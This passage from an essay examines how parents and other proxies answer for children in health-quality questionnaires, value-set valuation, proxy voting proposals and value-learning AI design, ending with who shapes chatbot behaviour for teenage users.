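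It can also matter which parent answers. In one study of 62 families, agreement about walking (kappa) was 0.71 between children and their mothers and 0.04 between the same children and their fathers. The study is small, but it would be risky for a system to ask whichever parent is listed first on a form.

When a parent and child disagree, the child's answer may be the inaccurate one. A six-year-old may misunderstand a question, or answer about this morning when the question is about the whole week. A task force of health economists found too little evidence to say whether children under eight can report their own quality of life reliably. *Health-Related Quality of Life in Children with Acute Leukaemia*, a 2026 review, puts the age for reliable self-report at about five if the questionnaire suits young children. Parent-child agreement averaged 0.39 in samples that included children under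 eight and 0.50 in samples that did not, a gap that could be due to chance. Researchers cannot measure agreement when children are too young to answer.

Asking parent and child together may help. In a study of children with asthma, parents' and children's separate answers barely agreed, with intraclass correlations of 0.02 and 0.17 on two versions of the questionnaire. The correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.74 when the parent answered with the child. Some of this increase is automatic because the child contributes to both sets of answers, and a confident parent could influence the child's answers. But a parent who hears her daughter say that her chest hurts at night can use that knowledge the next time she has to answer alone.

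### Parents' estimates of happiness

Happiness is harder still. López-Pérez and Wilson (2015), in *Parent-children discrepancies in the assessment of children's and adolescents' happiness*, asked 172 children aged 10 or 11 and 185 adolescents aged 15 or 16, from two Spanish schools, how happy they were in general. Their parents, nearly all mothers, estimated the answer without discussing it with them. Six months later the parents rated their own happiness. The averages on a scale from 0 to 10 were:

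| | Ages 10–11 | Ages 15–16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The child's own rating | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| The parent's estimate for the child | 9.3 | 5.6 |
| The parent's rating of herself | 8.9 | 6.3 |

The two groups of children were about equally happy. Parents of the younger group thought their children were happier than the children said, and parents of adolescents thought their children were less happy than the adolescents said. Within each group, parents' estimates had no detectable relationship with what their own children said.

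The estimates did correlate with the parents' own happiness, at between 0.25 and 0.38. The mothers' happiness was also unrelated to the children's own ratings, so the correlation probably doesn't arise because happy mothers have happy children. López-Pérez and Wilson conclude that parents used their own feelings as a starting point, which would be the same kind of projection found among relatives of adult patients.

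A complete lack of correlation is unusual. Other researchers have found weak but real agreement between parents and other informants on matters such as behaviour problems, and the pooled kappas for emotion are low but above zero. The adolescents' parents were also much less happy than the younger children's parents, and because the study covered only two schools, local factors could explain part of that difference. There is stronger support for the finding that the direction of the error can change. Parents of healthy ten-year-olds rated them happier than the children rated themselves, while parents of children with cancer tend to report more problems than the children do. A designer therefore cannot correct parents' answers by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

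### Reporting behaviour instead of feelings

Because of problems like these, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, recommends a different approach for patients who cannot report on themselves. Its guidance *Patient-Focused Drug Development*, made final in October 2025, favours an observer's record of the patient's observable behaviour "rather than a proxy-reported measure", according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. In a trial of a drug for ear infections, a mother would record how often her baby cried, pulled at his ear or refused milk, instead of scoring his pain out of ten.

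This limits parents to the kind of question they answer well. It also makes mistakes easier to find, because a nurse or a camera could also record how often the baby cried. But someone still has to decide what the crying means. A baby who stops crying may be comfortable or exhausted, and the behaviour alone will not always show which, just as Nell's pointing did not show whether she wanted more treats. Under the FDA's approach, the researchers who choose which behaviours to count make that judgement instead of the parent. They can at least make it openly and apply the same rule to every baby in the trial.

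A value-learning system could divide its questions the same way. It could ask a father whether his daughter has slept, eaten and played with other children since the family moved, and treat his view of how she feels about the move as much weaker evidence.

### Putting a number on a state of health

Once someone has completed the questionnaire, researchers look up the value of the child's health state in a value set, a country-specific list that assigns one number to each of the 243 possible states. Under the EuroQol Group's standard protocol for the EQ-5D-Y-3L, researchers build this list in two steps, both based on responses from adults in the general population.

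In the first step, at least 500 and preferably 1,000 adults choose between pairs of health states in an online survey. In one state, a child might have a lot of pain but walk normally, while in the other the child has no pain but can hardly walk. Each adult makes 15 choices, "considering your views about a 10-year-old child". Researchers then use a statistical model to find the weights that best explain the choices. These weights show how much worse pain is than trouble walking, but not how either compares with being dead, so researchers cannot yet use them to calculate QALYs.

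In the second step, about 200 other adults make that comparison in interviews by trading years of life for better health. An interviewer asks a woman to imagine a ten-year-old who will live for ten years with a lot of problems in everything and then die. The interviewer compares this with a shorter life in full health, varying its length until the woman finds the two equally good. If she settles on two years, the value of the health state is 2 / 10 = 0.2.

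If someone thinks a health state is worse than being dead, the interviewer adds ten healthy years before the ten years in that state. Someone who thinks these 20 years are only as good as eight healthy years would give up two healthy years to avoid the ten bad ones, so the state's value is (8 − 10) / 10 = −0.2.

Suppose the average value for the worst state is 0.2. All five problems together then lower the value by 0.8 from full health. If the choices in the first step show that severe pain accounts for 30% of that drop, severe pain alone lowers the value by 0.24, and the health state of a child with severe pain and no other problems has a value of 0.76.

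The protocol uses two steps because adults are reluctant to give up any part of a child's life. A man might give up three of his own ten years to escape severe pain, but only one of a child's ten. By the formula, life with that pain has a value of 0.7 for him and 0.9 for the child. Yet he may think the pain is worse for her and still be unwilling to give up more of her life. The value combines his view of the pain with his reluctance to shorten her life. The online choices avoid this problem because they don't involve how long anyone lives.

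### Whose life the adult imagines

The phrase "your views about a 10-year-old child" is a request for the adult's own opinion, not for what the child would choose. Of the four questions to the father about moving abroad, it is therefore closest to the questions of what is good for his daughter or what he wants for her. The respondent may not have a real child in mind.

Hitch, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *The Influence of Perspective on the Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-3L*, tested how much adults' answers depend on whom they are asked to imagine. They randomly assigned 2,080 adults in the UK to think about a four-year-old, a ten-year-old, a child of no stated age, another adult of the respondent's own age, or themselves. Everyone made the standard 15 choices and also used an online tool that doesn't involve trading years. In the tool, they ranked and weighted the five problems, said whether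 the worst state was better or worse than being dead, and placed that state on a scale.

| Who the adult imagined | Value of the worst state | Thought being dead was better | Weight on pain | Weight on looking after oneself |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A four-year-old | 0.20 | 19% | 33% | 7% |
| A ten-year-old | 0.26 | 18% | 31% | 11% |
| A child of no stated age | 0.20 | 25% | 31% | 11% |
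| Another adult | 0.18 | 25% | 26% | 20% |
| Themselves | 0.16 | 32% | 25% | 18% |

The last two columns come from the choices between pairs. Adults gave more weight to a child's pain than to their own. They gave less weight to a child's ability to wash and dress than to their own, presumably because most four-year-olds get help with that.

The values for the worst state are less clear. The gap between the values for a ten-year-old and for oneself is large enough to take seriously, but the gap between a child of no stated age and another adult is only 0.015, which could easily be due to chance in groups of under 300. Stating that the child was ten seems to have mattered about as much as whether the person was a child or an adult.

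Earlier studies disagree about how values for children differ from values for adults, and the direction of the difference depends on how researchers ask. Hitch and colleagues describe a study in which the same people answered from five perspectives in turn, and the weights on the five problems barely changed. Several studies that asked people to trade years of life found higher values for children than for adults, and in interviews many people said that a child's years were more precious. When researchers asked for simple ratings on a scale, people rated children's states lower. *Valuation of the EQ-5D-Y-5L Using DCE Methods*, a 2026 study of a version with five levels of severity, used choices that included length of life and allowed for people caring less about distant years. It found that pain and sadness took more off the value of a ten-year-old's life than off the respondent's own.

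In *Self vs. other, child vs. adult*, Lipman, Reckers-Droog and colleagues (2021) tested whether answers change because the person being considered is a child or because that person is someone other than the respondent. They surveyed 205 students and, in one perspective, asked them to imagine themselves as ten-year-olds. This comes closer to answering as a child would, but a 19-year-old student who imagines being ten still draws on what he has learned since. The differences between perspectives were small and varied by health state.

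None of these methods measures what a health state would mean to a particular child. A girl who swims every day and a girl who reads every day get the same value if both have a lot of trouble walking. Hibbard's modelled parent would know which girl she was answering for. But the public value set gives a child some protection from her parents' motives, because a father who misreports whether his daughter is in pain still can't change how much that pain counts.

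### What this does to funding

The differences between perspectives can decide whether a health service pays for a treatment, even though they look small. The table applies the values that Hitch and colleagues obtained to four invented treatments, each affecting ten years of a child's life.

| Treatment | QALYs gained, if adults imagined a ten-year-old | QALYs gained, if adults imagined themselves |
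| --- | --- | --- |
| Ends a lot of trouble looking after oneself | 1.17 | 1.54 |
| Ends a lot of pain | 1.80 | 1.92 |
| Restores a child from the worst state to full health | 7.38 | 8.42 |
| Keeps a child alive in the worst state | 2.62 | 1.58 |

Giving a bad health state a higher value makes curing it less worthwhile and prolonging life in it more worthwhile. Suppose the cure in the third row costs £200,000, the life-extending treatment in the fourth costs £50,000, and the health service pays up to £25,000 per QALY. With the values for a ten-year-old, the cure costs about £27,100 per QALY and the life-extending treatment about £19,100, so the service funds only the life-extending treatment. With adults' values for themselves, the same treatments for the same children cost about £23,800 and £31,600 per QALY respectively, so the service funds only the cure.

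So when adults rate a child's bad health as not so bad because they cannot bear to shorten her life, they may make it harder for her to get treatment that would improve her health. Probably few of them intend this. In one of the studies behind the protocol, most respondents gave different values for adults and children, but when asked directly, said that a health system should give both equal priority.

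Values can also differ more between countries than between perspectives. *Valuing Child Health* (2026) gives a US value of 0.079 for a ten-year-old in the worst state. In the UK, Rivero-Arias, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating a UK EQ-5D-Y-3L Value Set Using a Stakeholder-Informed Protocol*, found an average of −0.159 in interviews with 204 adults. Ten more years in that state would count as a gain of 0.8 QALYs by the American value and a loss of 1.6 by the British one. The British figure is a raw average, not yet part of a finished value set, and may change, but a negative final value would mean that keeping such a child alive counted against a treatment.

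### Asking adolescents

One alternative is to ask young people. *Understanding Canadian stakeholders' views on measuring and valuing health for children* reports that 12 of 15 people interviewed wanted children included. One said that adolescents are members of the public whose views matter "even if they're not taxpayers". Another wanted the values to come from people who use the services. *Child- versus adult-perspective composite time trade-off valuations for the EQ-5D-Y-3L*, a Hungarian study, mentions children's right to express their views and the worry that adults may not represent children's experiences accurately.

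Defenders of the standard protocol have three replies. The public pays for health care, so it should set the values. Most countries don't let people under 18 vote, so it would be odd to let them decide about the population's health. And the tasks are abstract and involve death, so children might misunderstand them or find them upsetting.

The argument about taxes is weak because researchers recruit adults from the general population without excluding those who pay little or no tax. The comparison with voting is stronger, but it depends on whether excluding children from elections is itself justified. The point about death is the most serious, although it is not only a problem for the young. *'Like holding the axe on who should live or not'* examines how both adolescents and adults experienced the tasks, and its title gives an idea of how the trade can feel.

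That objection applies to trading years of life, but much less to choosing between two states of health. Accordingly, 714 adolescents aged 11 to 17 and 1,669 adults chose between health states in the online survey for the new American value set, but only adults, 199 of them, traded years of life. The British study has the same design, and its survey of adolescents and adults was still running in November 2026.

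This is a sensible compromise, but it gives adolescents less influence than the sample sizes suggest. Their answers can affect how bad pain is rated compared with sadness, but not how bad the whole range of problems is rated compared with being dead, which is what changed the funding decisions above. The American researchers also weighted the answers to match the age mix of the population, where adults greatly outnumber 11- to 17-year-olds. Children under 11, including many who are old enough to fill in the questionnaire, have no say in either step.

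Comparing adults' values with adolescents' is also technically difficult. In *Comparison of Adult and Adolescent Preferences Toward EQ-5D-Y-3L Health States*, which covers Germany, Slovenia and Spain, adolescents answered for themselves while adults answered for a ten-year-old. Any difference between the two groups may therefore come from their age or from the person they had in mind. The British results show that changing the imagined person can change the answers of otherwise similar adults. Asking everyone to imagine themselves in the health state would remove the mismatch, but the adults would then be valuing an adult's life, in which washing and dressing without help matters more.

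For the youngest children, however, parents who are looking after a child that age may be better judges than the general public. *Valuing health states for infants and toddlers* points out that adults may remember being ten but not being one, and that questionnaires for babies have little in common with those for adults. The paper leaves open whether researchers should ask only parents or make sure that the sample includes enough of them. Asking only parents would come close to Hibbard's rule, except that the answers would be averaged over many families.

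### What health agencies had decided by 2026

Health agencies internationally have given much firmer instructions for adults than for children, as Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2021) found in *Valuing child health*, a report for NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England. In August 2026, NICE confirmed that it would adopt a new value set for the EQ-5D-5L, a questionnaire for adults, according to ABPI's *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*. Three months later there was still no British value set for the EQ-5D-Y-3L, although a NICE employee was among the researchers working on one.

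Other places have made different choices about whose preferences to use. The American value set of May 2026 includes adolescents' preferences. *Value set of EQ-5D-Y-3L for Hong Kong*, published two months earlier, relies on adults who imagined a child. *Valuing EQ-5D-Y*, a 2022 review, accepts that every value set for children rests on a judgement about whose preferences are relevant, and that there is no standard approach across questionnaires. This judgement is about what Baum calls standing, and better statistics will not settle it.

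### Whether parents predict or correct

Value sets leave out the child's own parents, so they cannot show whether a parent who is asked to choose for her child predicts what the child would choose or picks what she thinks the child ought to choose. *Parental Paternalism and Patience* (Kiessling, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2021) separated the two in an experiment with 990 children aged 6 to 16 and 1,120 parents in rural Bangladesh.

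Each child filled in 12 sheets, dividing stars worth money between an earlier and a later date. The dates and rates of return differed between sheets. On one sheet, the child could have 8 stars today, 12 stars in a month, or a mixture such as 4 today and 6 in a month. In a separate room, each parent first made the same choices for herself. She then predicted the child's choice on every sheet, and was paid if a randomly drawn prediction was right. She also stated what she would choose for the child.

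Like most people, the children took more of the money early when "early" meant today than when it meant a month from now, although the wait for the rest was equally long. Economists call this present bias and measure it with β, the factor by which people multiply the value of any reward that does not come today. A β of 1 means no bias, and a β of 0.83 means that any later reward loses an extra 17% of its value because it is not immediate.

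| | Average share taken early | Extra share taken early when "early" was today | β |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Children's own choices | 68% | 7 points | 0.83 |
| Parents' predictions | 57% | 6 points | 0.83 |
| Parents' choices for the child | 66% | 3 points | 0.93 |

Parents as a group predicted their children's present bias almost exactly, but when they chose for the children, their choices showed only about half as much of it. The same parents therefore answered differently depending on whether they were asked what the child would do or what the child should get.

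Overall, parents chose less patiently for their children than they predicted the children would choose for themselves. They expected the children to take 57% early but chose to give them 66% early. They wanted the appeal of getting something today to matter less, but they did not want the children to wait for everything. Their choices for the children were also about twice as strongly related to their choices for themselves as to their predictions, so they were giving the children much of what they would have liked themselves.

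On average, the parents' choices for their children (66%) were very close to the children's own choices (68%). But the parents had overestimated their children's patience by 11 points, and then chose less patience for them than they had predicted. A researcher testing proxy answers who had asked only for the parents' choices might have wrongly concluded that parents predict their children very well.

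Kiessling and colleagues also measured how much parents would pay to overrule their children's choices. A die roll decided whose choice counted, and the parent's normally had a one in six chance. Parents received 100 taka and could spend 10 of them on each further side of the die, so 50 taka made their choice certain to count. The 55% of parents who paid spent 34 taka on average, about 7% of a household's daily income, and the choices they made for their children showed almost no present bias. Among parents with two children in the study, 22% paid to overrule only one of them, so the wish to interfere depends on the child as well as on the parent.

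The two beliefs that best predicted paying were that patience is important for success in life and that "I know better what is good for my child than he or she does". Few parents agreed that they wanted to take the money themselves. Parents who paid also described themselves as warmer and stricter than other parents did. On this evidence, the parents most determined to replace a child's answer are often affectionate, so screening guardians for neglect or hostility would not identify them.

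The experiment involved small sums, one kind of choice and one rural population, so it cannot show how often parents elsewhere would correct a child's view about moving abroad or having an operation. It does show that parents can keep prediction and choice apart when they are asked for each separately and paid for accuracy. A designer could copy this by asking a modelled parent for both numbers and labelling each. The gap between them measures how much of the answer is the parent's own, and when it is small, it hardly matters which question Hibbard meant.

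The children of parents who paid were less drawn to immediate rewards, even after the researchers allowed for the parents' patience. The data come from a single point in time, so they cannot show that interference caused this. If it did, some of the parents' corrections would become accurate predictions of what the children wanted as they grew up.

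## Votes for children cast by their parents

In health surveys, parents usually describe their children and other adults supply the values. Proxy voting would give parents more power in elections than they have in these surveys, by letting them vote on their children's behalf. Many people call the idea Demeny voting, after the demographer Paul Demeny, who suggested it in a 1986 paper on policies to raise birth rates. As in Hibbard's average, each child would count as one person and an adult would answer for them.

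### Whose vote it is

*Hearing the voice of future generations* (Kamijo, Hizen and Saijo, 2015) reports that Demeny wanted each parent to cast half a vote per child, and that others would give the whole vote to the mother. Aoki and Vaithianathan's *Intergenerational Voter Preference Survey* (2012) includes another option, in which mothers vote for daughters and fathers for sons. The child takes over the vote on reaching voting age, so the date of the handover is known in advance.

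German lawyers distinguish two legal forms of these votes. In the first, the extra vote belongs to the parent, who may use it as she likes. The German parliament's research service, Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2017), notes that this avoids conflict when a mother and her son support opposite parties, but that even supporters of votes for children think it breaks the rule that every voter has the same number of votes. In the second, the vote belongs to the child and the parent only casts it. This keeps one vote per person but conflicts with the voting age in the constitution. The legal opinions collected by Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages (2019) differ on whether amending the constitution would be enough to allow it.

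The idea is older than Demeny. Mehr Demokratie's *Kinder- und Stellvertreterwahlrecht* (2025) recounts that from 1893 Belgium gave an extra vote to men with legitimate descendants, and that in 1915 the Prussian government tried to add a children's component to its class-based voting system. The German parliament debated a motion for children's votes in 2004 and another in its next term, and Hungary considered extra votes for mothers in 2011. None of these three proposals became law.

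### The case for proxy votes

Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) note in *Give Parents the Vote* that about 23% of American citizens are under 18. These children must obey the law and have interests of their own, which politicians can safely neglect. The paper's main example is the COVID pandemic, when bars reopened while schools stayed closed. Children are usually denied the vote on the ground that they are not competent to use it. Kleinfeld and Sachs think a parent should therefore vote for the child, just as a parent sues or consents to surgery for a child who is not competent to do so.

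They also argue that the present system is not neutral, because in effect it already lets strangers vote on children's behalf. American states receive seats in Congress according to their total population, including children, and districts have roughly equal populations. Suppose one district of 10,000 people has 4,000 children and another has 1,000. Each elects one representative, so 6,000 adults in the first have as much power as 9,000 in the second. A childless adult in the first district therefore has one and a half times the say of an adult in the second.

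Under their proposal, a single parent with one child would receive a ballot worth two votes. Two parents with one child would each receive a ballot worth one and a half votes, and could vote for different candidates. A parent could also ask for separate ballots and vote one way for herself and another for her child. If one of the two parents did not vote, the child would lose half her vote.

Only people who can vote themselves could act as proxies, and institutions could not. An American child whose parents are both foreign citizens would therefore normally have no proxy, and neither would many children in care. Kleinfeld and Sachs argue that people without a proxy would still gain from votes cast for others like them. That may be true of school funding, but those votes are less likely to help with problems peculiar to children in care, because few of the parents voting would know about those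 problems.

### Unequal votes

The legal scholar Tom Ginsburg objected to the Hungarian idea, arguing that giving families more votes undermines the political rights of people who choose not to have families. Kleinfeld and Sachs reply that a household of six contains more people than a household of two, and that "one person, one vote" requires counting them all.

Fishkin (2025), in *It Takes a Village . . . But Let the Teenagers Vote*, objects that voting differs from choosing a child's medical treatment because it is how a community makes a collective choice. He says that each voter should vote for what she thinks best for everyone, and that each is entitled to an equal vote. A mother of three may know her own children best, but this does not entitle her to four times her neighbour's say about what is best for the country.

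The dispute over whether parents should cast votes for their children depends on what a vote expresses. If a vote expresses an interest, the interests of children go uncounted when they have no vote. But if it expresses a judgement about the common good, a baby has no judgement to pass on, so a mother who votes for her baby is expressing her own judgement a second time.

Fishkin's objection applies to some AI designs more than others. It has little force against Hibbard's agent, which evaluates how good each person's own life would be, so leaving out a child would omit a life. Baum discusses systems that combine people's ethical views. In such a system, it would be hard to justify counting a mother's views on animal welfare once for herself and three more times for her children.

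### Parents who vote for themselves

The political scientist Andrew Rehfeld predicted that proxy votes would mostly bring people aged 30 to 50 benefits unrelated to children. Kleinfeld and Sachs answer that childless voters are presumably at least as selfish, and that parents only have to represent their children better than a typical voter in the district does. Most parents probably meet this modest requirement on matters such as schools and playgrounds.

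In *Give Young Adults the Vote*, Stephanopoulos (2025) doubts that parents would represent their children well on politics in general. He says parents are more conservative than their children and less willing to accept costs now for benefits much later. If parents cast their extra votes as they cast their own, the typical voter's position would hardly change. Stephanopoulos thinks young adults would represent children better because their politics are much closer to children's.

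This objection assumes that a proxy should report what the child prefers. Kleinfeld and Sachs think a parent's job is to decide what is in the child's interests, even against the child's wishes. Their view is more convincing for a six-year-old, since a voter's agreement with her about political parties is little evidence that the voter understands her needs. Stephanopoulos's point is much stronger for a sixteen-year-old with considered views, but it is also a reason to let her vote for herself.

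Fishkin proposes this, citing evidence that high school students are as able to vote as young adults. SRzG (2026), a German foundation that campaigns for future generations, goes further and would let young people of any age add themselves to the electoral register. It would notify 16- and 17-year-olds automatically. It rejects proxy votes by parents because it believes voting should be personal.

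Lowering the voting age helps the children who can already form a view. Lowering it from 18 to 16 would give votes to 16- and 17-year-olds, two of the 18 year groups now excluded, and leave out about 89% of children. Letting children register to vote at any age would remove the cut-off, but a baby cannot register, and a six-year-old who did would presumably have had a lot of help from a parent. Kleinfeld and Sachs take no position on the right voting age, because some children will be below it wherever it is set.

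In *What Is Voting For?*, their reply to both critics, Kleinfeld and Sachs (2025) say that all four scholars think the present system is wrong, and that the disagreement comes down to whether parents are the right people to represent their children politically.

### How people use a second vote

Aoki and Vaithianathan surveyed 1,027 Japanese parents online in December 2011. Each had a child under 20, the voting age in Japan at the time. The parents first chose the most important policy from a list of eleven, and later chose the most important one for their youngest child.

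| Policy | Parents' first answer | Their answer for the child |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment | 26% | 15% |
| Support for raising children | 16% | 24% |
| Pensions | 15% | 4% |
| Security | 13% | 15% |
| Education | 8% | 30% |

Parents clearly distinguished their child's needs from their own priorities, or at least from the country's, since the first question did not specify whom the policy was for. But the difference almost disappeared when they chose parties. The Liberal Democratic Party, for example, got 19% of the parents' own hypothetical votes and 16% of the votes they would cast for their children. The smaller Your Party was the only one that did noticeably better among the children's votes, with 15% against 12%.

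Aoki and Vaithianathan suggest that the parties all courted older voters, so parents had no obvious party to choose for a child. They also suspect that some parents used the second vote for themselves. When the survey first asked parents which party they supported, 61% said none. After it introduced a vote for the child, only 40% chose no party for themselves. With two votes, someone who half liked two parties could support both. Your Party was not particularly associated with education, which makes this explanation more plausible.

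The questions were hypothetical, and asking about parent and child on one form may have encouraged respondents to answer differently for each. Even so, the results give designers a reason to be wary of letting guardians choose only between ready-made options. A father may know that his daughter needs better schools but have no way to express it. Hibbard's agent would do better because the father could rate any future it showed him.

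Kamijo and colleagues used real money. They put 111 Japanese students into groups of three, with two members as the "present generation" and one as the "future generation", who could not vote. The present members chose among three divisions:

| Division | Each present member receives | The future member receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 700 yen | 300 yen |
| B | 500 yen | 500 yen |
| C | 300 yen | 700 yen |

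Some groups played for twice these amounts. Each of the two present members first had one vote. In a second round, one of them received an extra vote and was told to use it on behalf of the future member, but nobody enforced this.

Of the 37 students who received two votes, 30 had chosen division A in the first round. Sixteen of these 30 used both votes for A, while the other 14 used at least one for a division that was better for the future member. So nearly half of the apparently selfish voters followed the instructions, even for a stranger. Twelve of the 21 men used both votes for A, compared with 4 of the 16 women.

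Some of the students left with one vote also changed their votes. Of the eighteen who had chosen B or C in the first round, ten switched to A once the other voter had a proxy vote. They may have been trying to balance the result, or felt that the future member was now someone else's responsibility. Overall, the share of votes for A did not change significantly.

Parents presumably care more about their children than students care about strangers, so the experiment may understate how faithfully parents would vote. "Selfish" is also too harsh a word for some of the students, because division A paid the group the most in total. The switching still matters for any system that counts proxy answers, because a childless neighbour may now consider a town's children when he rates its future, but stop if he knows that their parents will answer for them.

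### What the proxies add up to

In a system that averages the ratings of *N* people, a sole guardian of *n* children supplies *n* + 1 of the *N* ratings. Two guardians who share the children equally each supply 1 + *n*/2.

Suppose a mother of three rates future X 0.2 higher than future Y and submits the same ratings for each of her children. Together, her four sets of ratings favour X by 0.8. A childless neighbour who prefers Y can cancel this only by rating Y 0.8 higher than X. If she rated X 0.3 higher than Y, her four sets would favour X by 1.2, and he could not cancel that because ratings run only from 0 to 1.

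A quarter of the world's people are under 15. Adding three more year groups of the same average size brings the share under 18 to roughly 30%. If guardians answered for all of them, proxies would supply about three in ten entries, not counting those for adults who are not competent. In the United States, parents who live with their children are about 19% of the population. By Kleinfeld and Sachs's figures, they would control about 42% of the entries, or an average of 2.2 each.

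With this many entries, it matters whether guardians make the same mistakes. If some rate future X too high for their children and others rate it too low, the errors largely cancel in an average over billions of people. But if guardians everywhere overrate X by 0.1, the world average for X rises by 0.03, which could decide a close choice. Projection could produce such a shared error wherever parents as a group want something that children do not. When the system makes a decision about one family, other guardians' errors cannot offset the father's mistake.

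### Gaining influence by changing the population

Counting everyone's values also gives groups a reason to change the makeup of the population. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, examines how people could influence an AI system that follows a society's combined values. They could change individuals' values or change which individuals exist, in the most extreme case by killing people who disagree. Baum argues that past genocides already bias any such system, because Indigenous peoples, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations, would otherwise be far more numerous.

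Groups can also change which people are born. Baum's examples are Israel's fertility policy, which aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilisation of minorities in many countries. He adds that if AI systems had standing, someone could gain a majority by copying software.

Proxy answers make population policy a much faster way to gain influence, though Baum does not discuss guardians in this context. Suppose an eastern region has 600 adults and 300 children, and a western region has 400 adults and 800 children. The east has 60% of the entries if only adults count, but the west has 57% (1,200 of 2,100) if parents also answer for their children. Each child then adds an entry with a parent's opinion from birth. Otherwise, the west would have to wait for its children to grow up, and some of them would then disagree with their parents.

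Few couples would have a baby to get another entry. Of the 965 people in the Japanese survey who opposed proxy voting, only six said their main reason was that people would have more children to get votes. Governments are a more serious worry, especially if the system is powerful. Baum suggests that states might take extreme measures to influence a superintelligent system, because so much would depend on its values.

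A designer could prevent this by fixing the list of people on a certain day, but anyone born later would have no say in the future they will live in. Baum accepts that some changes to the group are improvements, so designers need a separate ethical standard to tell good changes from bad ones. As with standing, designers cannot leave that choice to the system.

### People who will never vote for themselves

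Children's proxy votes end when they grow up, but some adults would need a proxy all their lives. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argued in 2009 that equal respect requires that people with cognitive disabilities have an equal right to vote and to serve on juries. If a woman's disability is so severe that she cannot form a view about candidates, Nussbaum would have her guardian cast a vote in her interests, just as guardians already manage property. Without that extra vote, the woman's interests do not count, because even a guardian who votes with her in mind has only one vote for two people.

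Wasserman and McMahan, in *Cognitive Surrogacy, Assisted Participation, and Moral Status*, reply that this reasoning applies to many more cases than Nussbaum intends. If surrogate voting is meant to protect interests, animals have interests too. Wolves would benefit from surrogates who voted against Sarah Palin, who supported shooting them from helicopters. If it is meant to respect human dignity, infants and children have dignity, yet no society gives them surrogate voters and hardly anyone thinks this insults them. A twelve-year-old seems to have a stronger claim to take part than an adult who cannot form any political view. They conclude that full moral status does not entail a right to vote.

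Kleinfeld and Sachs accept the comparison with children but draw the opposite conclusion, that children and incapacitated adults should both have proxy votes. They can also answer the point about wolves, because they hold that votes belong to members of a political community, not to everyone an election affects. A German living in Germany may have a lot at stake in an American election but has no claim to vote in it.

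A system meant to serve everyone affected cannot use citizenship to decide whose interests count. Moret argues that it should include every sentient being. But if a human proxy submitted a full entry for each animal, proxies would supply nearly all the entries, because animals vastly outnumber people. The entries for fish alone would outnumber those for humans. This is a strong reason not to treat every interest as a separate vote of equal weight.

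Wasserman and McMahan also argue that a surrogate cannot exercise this woman's right to vote. Voting means making a decision, and she has not made one for her guardian to carry out. Competent voters may vote foolishly, but her guardian cannot responsibly do so for her; he can only protect her interests.

They contrast Nussbaum with Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, who also want trustees to represent people who cannot judge their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey openly describe this as excluding those people from the vote to protect them. A guardian might mark the same ballot on either account, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey do not pretend that the woman has chosen anything. Calling the ballot her vote would not satisfy the committee that monitors the UN disability convention, which rejects best interests as the standard for adults.

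### Votes or evidence

An AI system could treat a guardian's answer as a vote or as evidence about the child's interests. Suppose the father who wants to move abroad rates his daughter's future there at 0.9. If his answer is a vote, the system enters 0.9 for her, whatever else it knows. If his answer is evidence, the system combines it with other evidence, such as a rating of 0.3 from her speech therapist. If earlier cases justify giving the therapist's judgement twice the weight of the father's, the system enters (0.9 + 2 × 0.3) / 3 = 0.5. The girl counts as one full person in the average either way, but the system can treat her father as mistaken only if his answer is evidence.

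There are good reasons to count a parent's answer in an election as a vote, without judging how well the parent understands the child. Ballots are secret, and officials who could decide which parents understood their children could use that power to silence opponents. Kleinfeld and Sachs would add that parents have the authority to define their children's interests as well as to act on them. This is plausible for religion, where there may be no neutral fact for anyone else to discover, but much less plausible for an ear infection or a speech delay.

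On most matters, it seems better for a value-learning system to treat guardians' answers as evidence of children's interests than to count them as votes. The system can ask a father for his reasons and detect when the rating he gives for his daughter merely repeats his own. Treating answers as evidence also weakens the incentive to gain influence by having more children. A region with more children would still have more entries, but each would reflect the best estimate of that child's interests instead of counting the parents' opinions again.

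The drawback is that somebody must decide how much weight to give each source. Hibbard wanted people to rate their own lives so that nobody else would have this power, and a system that discounted every parent who disagreed with it would have taken that power itself. Designers could reduce this danger by setting the weights publicly, before anyone knew which families or choices they would affect, and by letting guardians challenge the weights.

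## Chatbots used by minors: who decides how they behave

If a system treats guardians' answers as evidence, somebody has to decide how much those answers count. For the chatbots teenagers use today, the company that runs the chatbot mostly decides. It writes the rules, and parents can change some settings. Teenagers can refuse their parents' control but not the company's.

### Who supplies the ratings

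A chatbot's behaviour comes partly from annotators' ratings, through a reward model, and partly from written rules. Developers write down how they want the model to behave, then train and test it against that text. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its text the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which neither users nor app developers can override, from defaults, which they can. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, and dozens of people have written parts of the text.

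Developers seldom disclose whether any of their raters are minors. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), many preference judgements come from a very small group of annotators, who sometimes work for the developer. In one project with more than 13,000 volunteers, the median age was 26, so some could have been teenagers, but the figure doesn't show that any were. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a Google report on its Gemini models that mentions considering age diversity in "certain data creation and evaluation initiatives", and notes that these may not include preference ratings.

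Public consultations are only slightly clearer. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked responses to sensitive prompts, and OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec as a result. OpenAI says the participants varied widely in age but does not mention any effort to recruit children. It also admits that participants judged each kind of behaviour in isolation, so they could say whether they wanted erotica, for example, without considering children's safety.

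Teenagers may still influence training as users. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two responses and asks which is better, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presumes that these choices help train later reward models. By default, OpenAI may also use teenagers' conversations to improve its models. If a teenager has linked her account to a parent's, the parent decides whether to allow this. A mother who opts out to protect her daughter's privacy also removes one of the few ways her daughter can affect how the chatbot behaves.

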